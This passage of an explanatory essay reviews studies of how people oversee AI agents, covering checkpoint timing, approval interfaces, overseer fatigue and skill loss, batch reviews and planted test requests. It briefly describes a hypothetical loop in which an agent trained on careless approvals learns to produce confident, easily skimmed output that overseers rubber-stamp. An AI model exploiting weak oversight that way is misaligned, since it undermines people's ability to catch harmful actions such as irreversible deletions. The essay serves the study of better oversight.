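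Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. If she also checks after step 5, it has to redo only four, which takes 80 seconds. But if the mistake is at step 9, checking after step 5 only adds time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent. They saved about 29 percent when the agent's mistake came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints.

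The comparison was with checking only at the end, not with approving every step, so it doesn't show that a few checkpoints could safely replace eighty requests. The model also assumes that anyone who checks a faulty step will recognise the fault. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an error in five of 40 runs, though in two of those it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong.

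The model's biggest weakness for approvals is that it counts only time and treats every mistake as fixable by redoing the work. If an agent deletes the only copy of a tax return, redoing the work won't bring it back. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a checkpoint before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems.

### What people prefer and what they catch

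Large majorities preferred ConLeash and the checkpoints, but neither study shows that people caught more dangerous actions with them, and people's preferences are a poor substitute for measuring that. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before accepting a draft, some had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some about both, while others got neither kind of question.

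Questions about assumptions did the most to stop people from relying too heavily on the AI's work, and they didn't increase mental effort. Yet participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Asking both kinds worked no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have worked worse. For the principal's laptop, a useful question might be whether she might still need a file she hasn't opened for two years. These results come from writing tasks, though, so they may not apply to deletions.

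People can also feel more certain without judging better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. People given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had serious effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that chooses between designs by asking users which one they like, or how sure they feel, could easily choose the less protective one.

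### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Even when a request is well designed, the decision depends on the reader's skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when something goes wrong and they have to take over.

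They add that careless approvals could make agents harder to oversee. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, an agent trained on their approvals may learn to produce more of it. Users would then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals would become even less informative. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as hypothetical.

The argument combines two problems that need different remedies. Momentary overload ends when the queue shrinks, but a shorter queue doesn't reverse the lasting loss of skill that develops over months of not doing the work. Someone who has let an agent arrange her files for a year may no longer know where her tax records are, even when she is rested and has only one request to answer.

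The evidence for lasting loss from working with agents is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on AI use that found weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to spot abnormalities, an early study of brain activity during essay writing, and developers' reports of feeling distant from code they have to review. None of these measures whether a person who has approved requests for a year catches fewer dangerous ones. The slogan also misplaces the blame. A person who delegates a task loses practice at it whether or not she approves each step, so delegation probably does more lasting damage than oversight.

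### Delays, batches, breaks and tests

Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to support overseers, including questions that make people think before they approve, reviews of related actions in batches, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors. They ran no experiments, so evidence for these measures has to come from elsewhere.

The evidence on forced delays is mixed. Brief pauses helped in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' dialogs but didn't stop people from missing rare targets in visual search. Answering questions can also become routine, as when clinicians in Alabama often picked meaningless override reasons. Delays and questions will therefore probably work best if they appear only before rare, irreversible actions.

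In a batch review, the agent finishes a piece of work and the user judges all its changes together. Seeing them together gives her context that single requests lack, but a long list can hide the one item that matters, as unimportant alerts seem to have done in the warfarin study. Zhou and colleagues found that each check took 38 percent less time when people had to consider only the most recent steps, which is another reason to keep batches small. A batch of deletions should list personal documents before temporary files, and the software must delay any irreversible action until the review.

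The evidence for breaks depends on their length. A night away from warnings restored about half of people's lost attention in Vance and colleagues' study, but short breaks showed no sign of helping the Swedish helpline nurses.

Rotating reviewers has similar limits. The nurses' ratings hardly changed over a shift, so a fresh reviewer may help little when requests arrive at a moderate pace. She might help more at a faster pace, but she also has to learn what the agent is doing and why. Nobody can take over from the principal if the principal is the only one who knows what is in the folder.

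Planted test requests have the best experimental support, because Becker and colleagues' test images helped people find more real targets. If 2 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous and an organisation adds 20 tests that look dangerous but do nothing if approved, the share of requests that deserve refusal rises from 0.2 percent to about 2.2 percent. The reviewer then has more reason to look carefully. But the test images only helped people find targets similar to those images, so fake purchase requests probably wouldn't help reviewers catch a dangerous deletion.

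Tests also show how well a reviewer is doing, though 20 tests give only a rough estimate. If she catches ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test could be given a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could reuse to judge performance. A reviewer who fears for her job may learn to recognise the tests without getting better at spotting dangerous requests.

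### Keeping the skill to judge

If a reviewer misses test requests even when she is rested and has plenty of time, overload isn't the main problem. But she may never have had the skill to judge such requests, so an organisation would need an earlier test result to show that she had lost it.

To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. A programmer might write some code by hand each week, and the principal might sort her own folders a few times a year. The idea is plausible, because people tend to lose skills they don't use, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no trial showing how much practice overseers need. Practice also takes time that the agent was supposed to save.

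People who retain their knowledge through practice can still become complacent. A user who knows exactly where her tax records are can press "Allow" without reading the folder's name.
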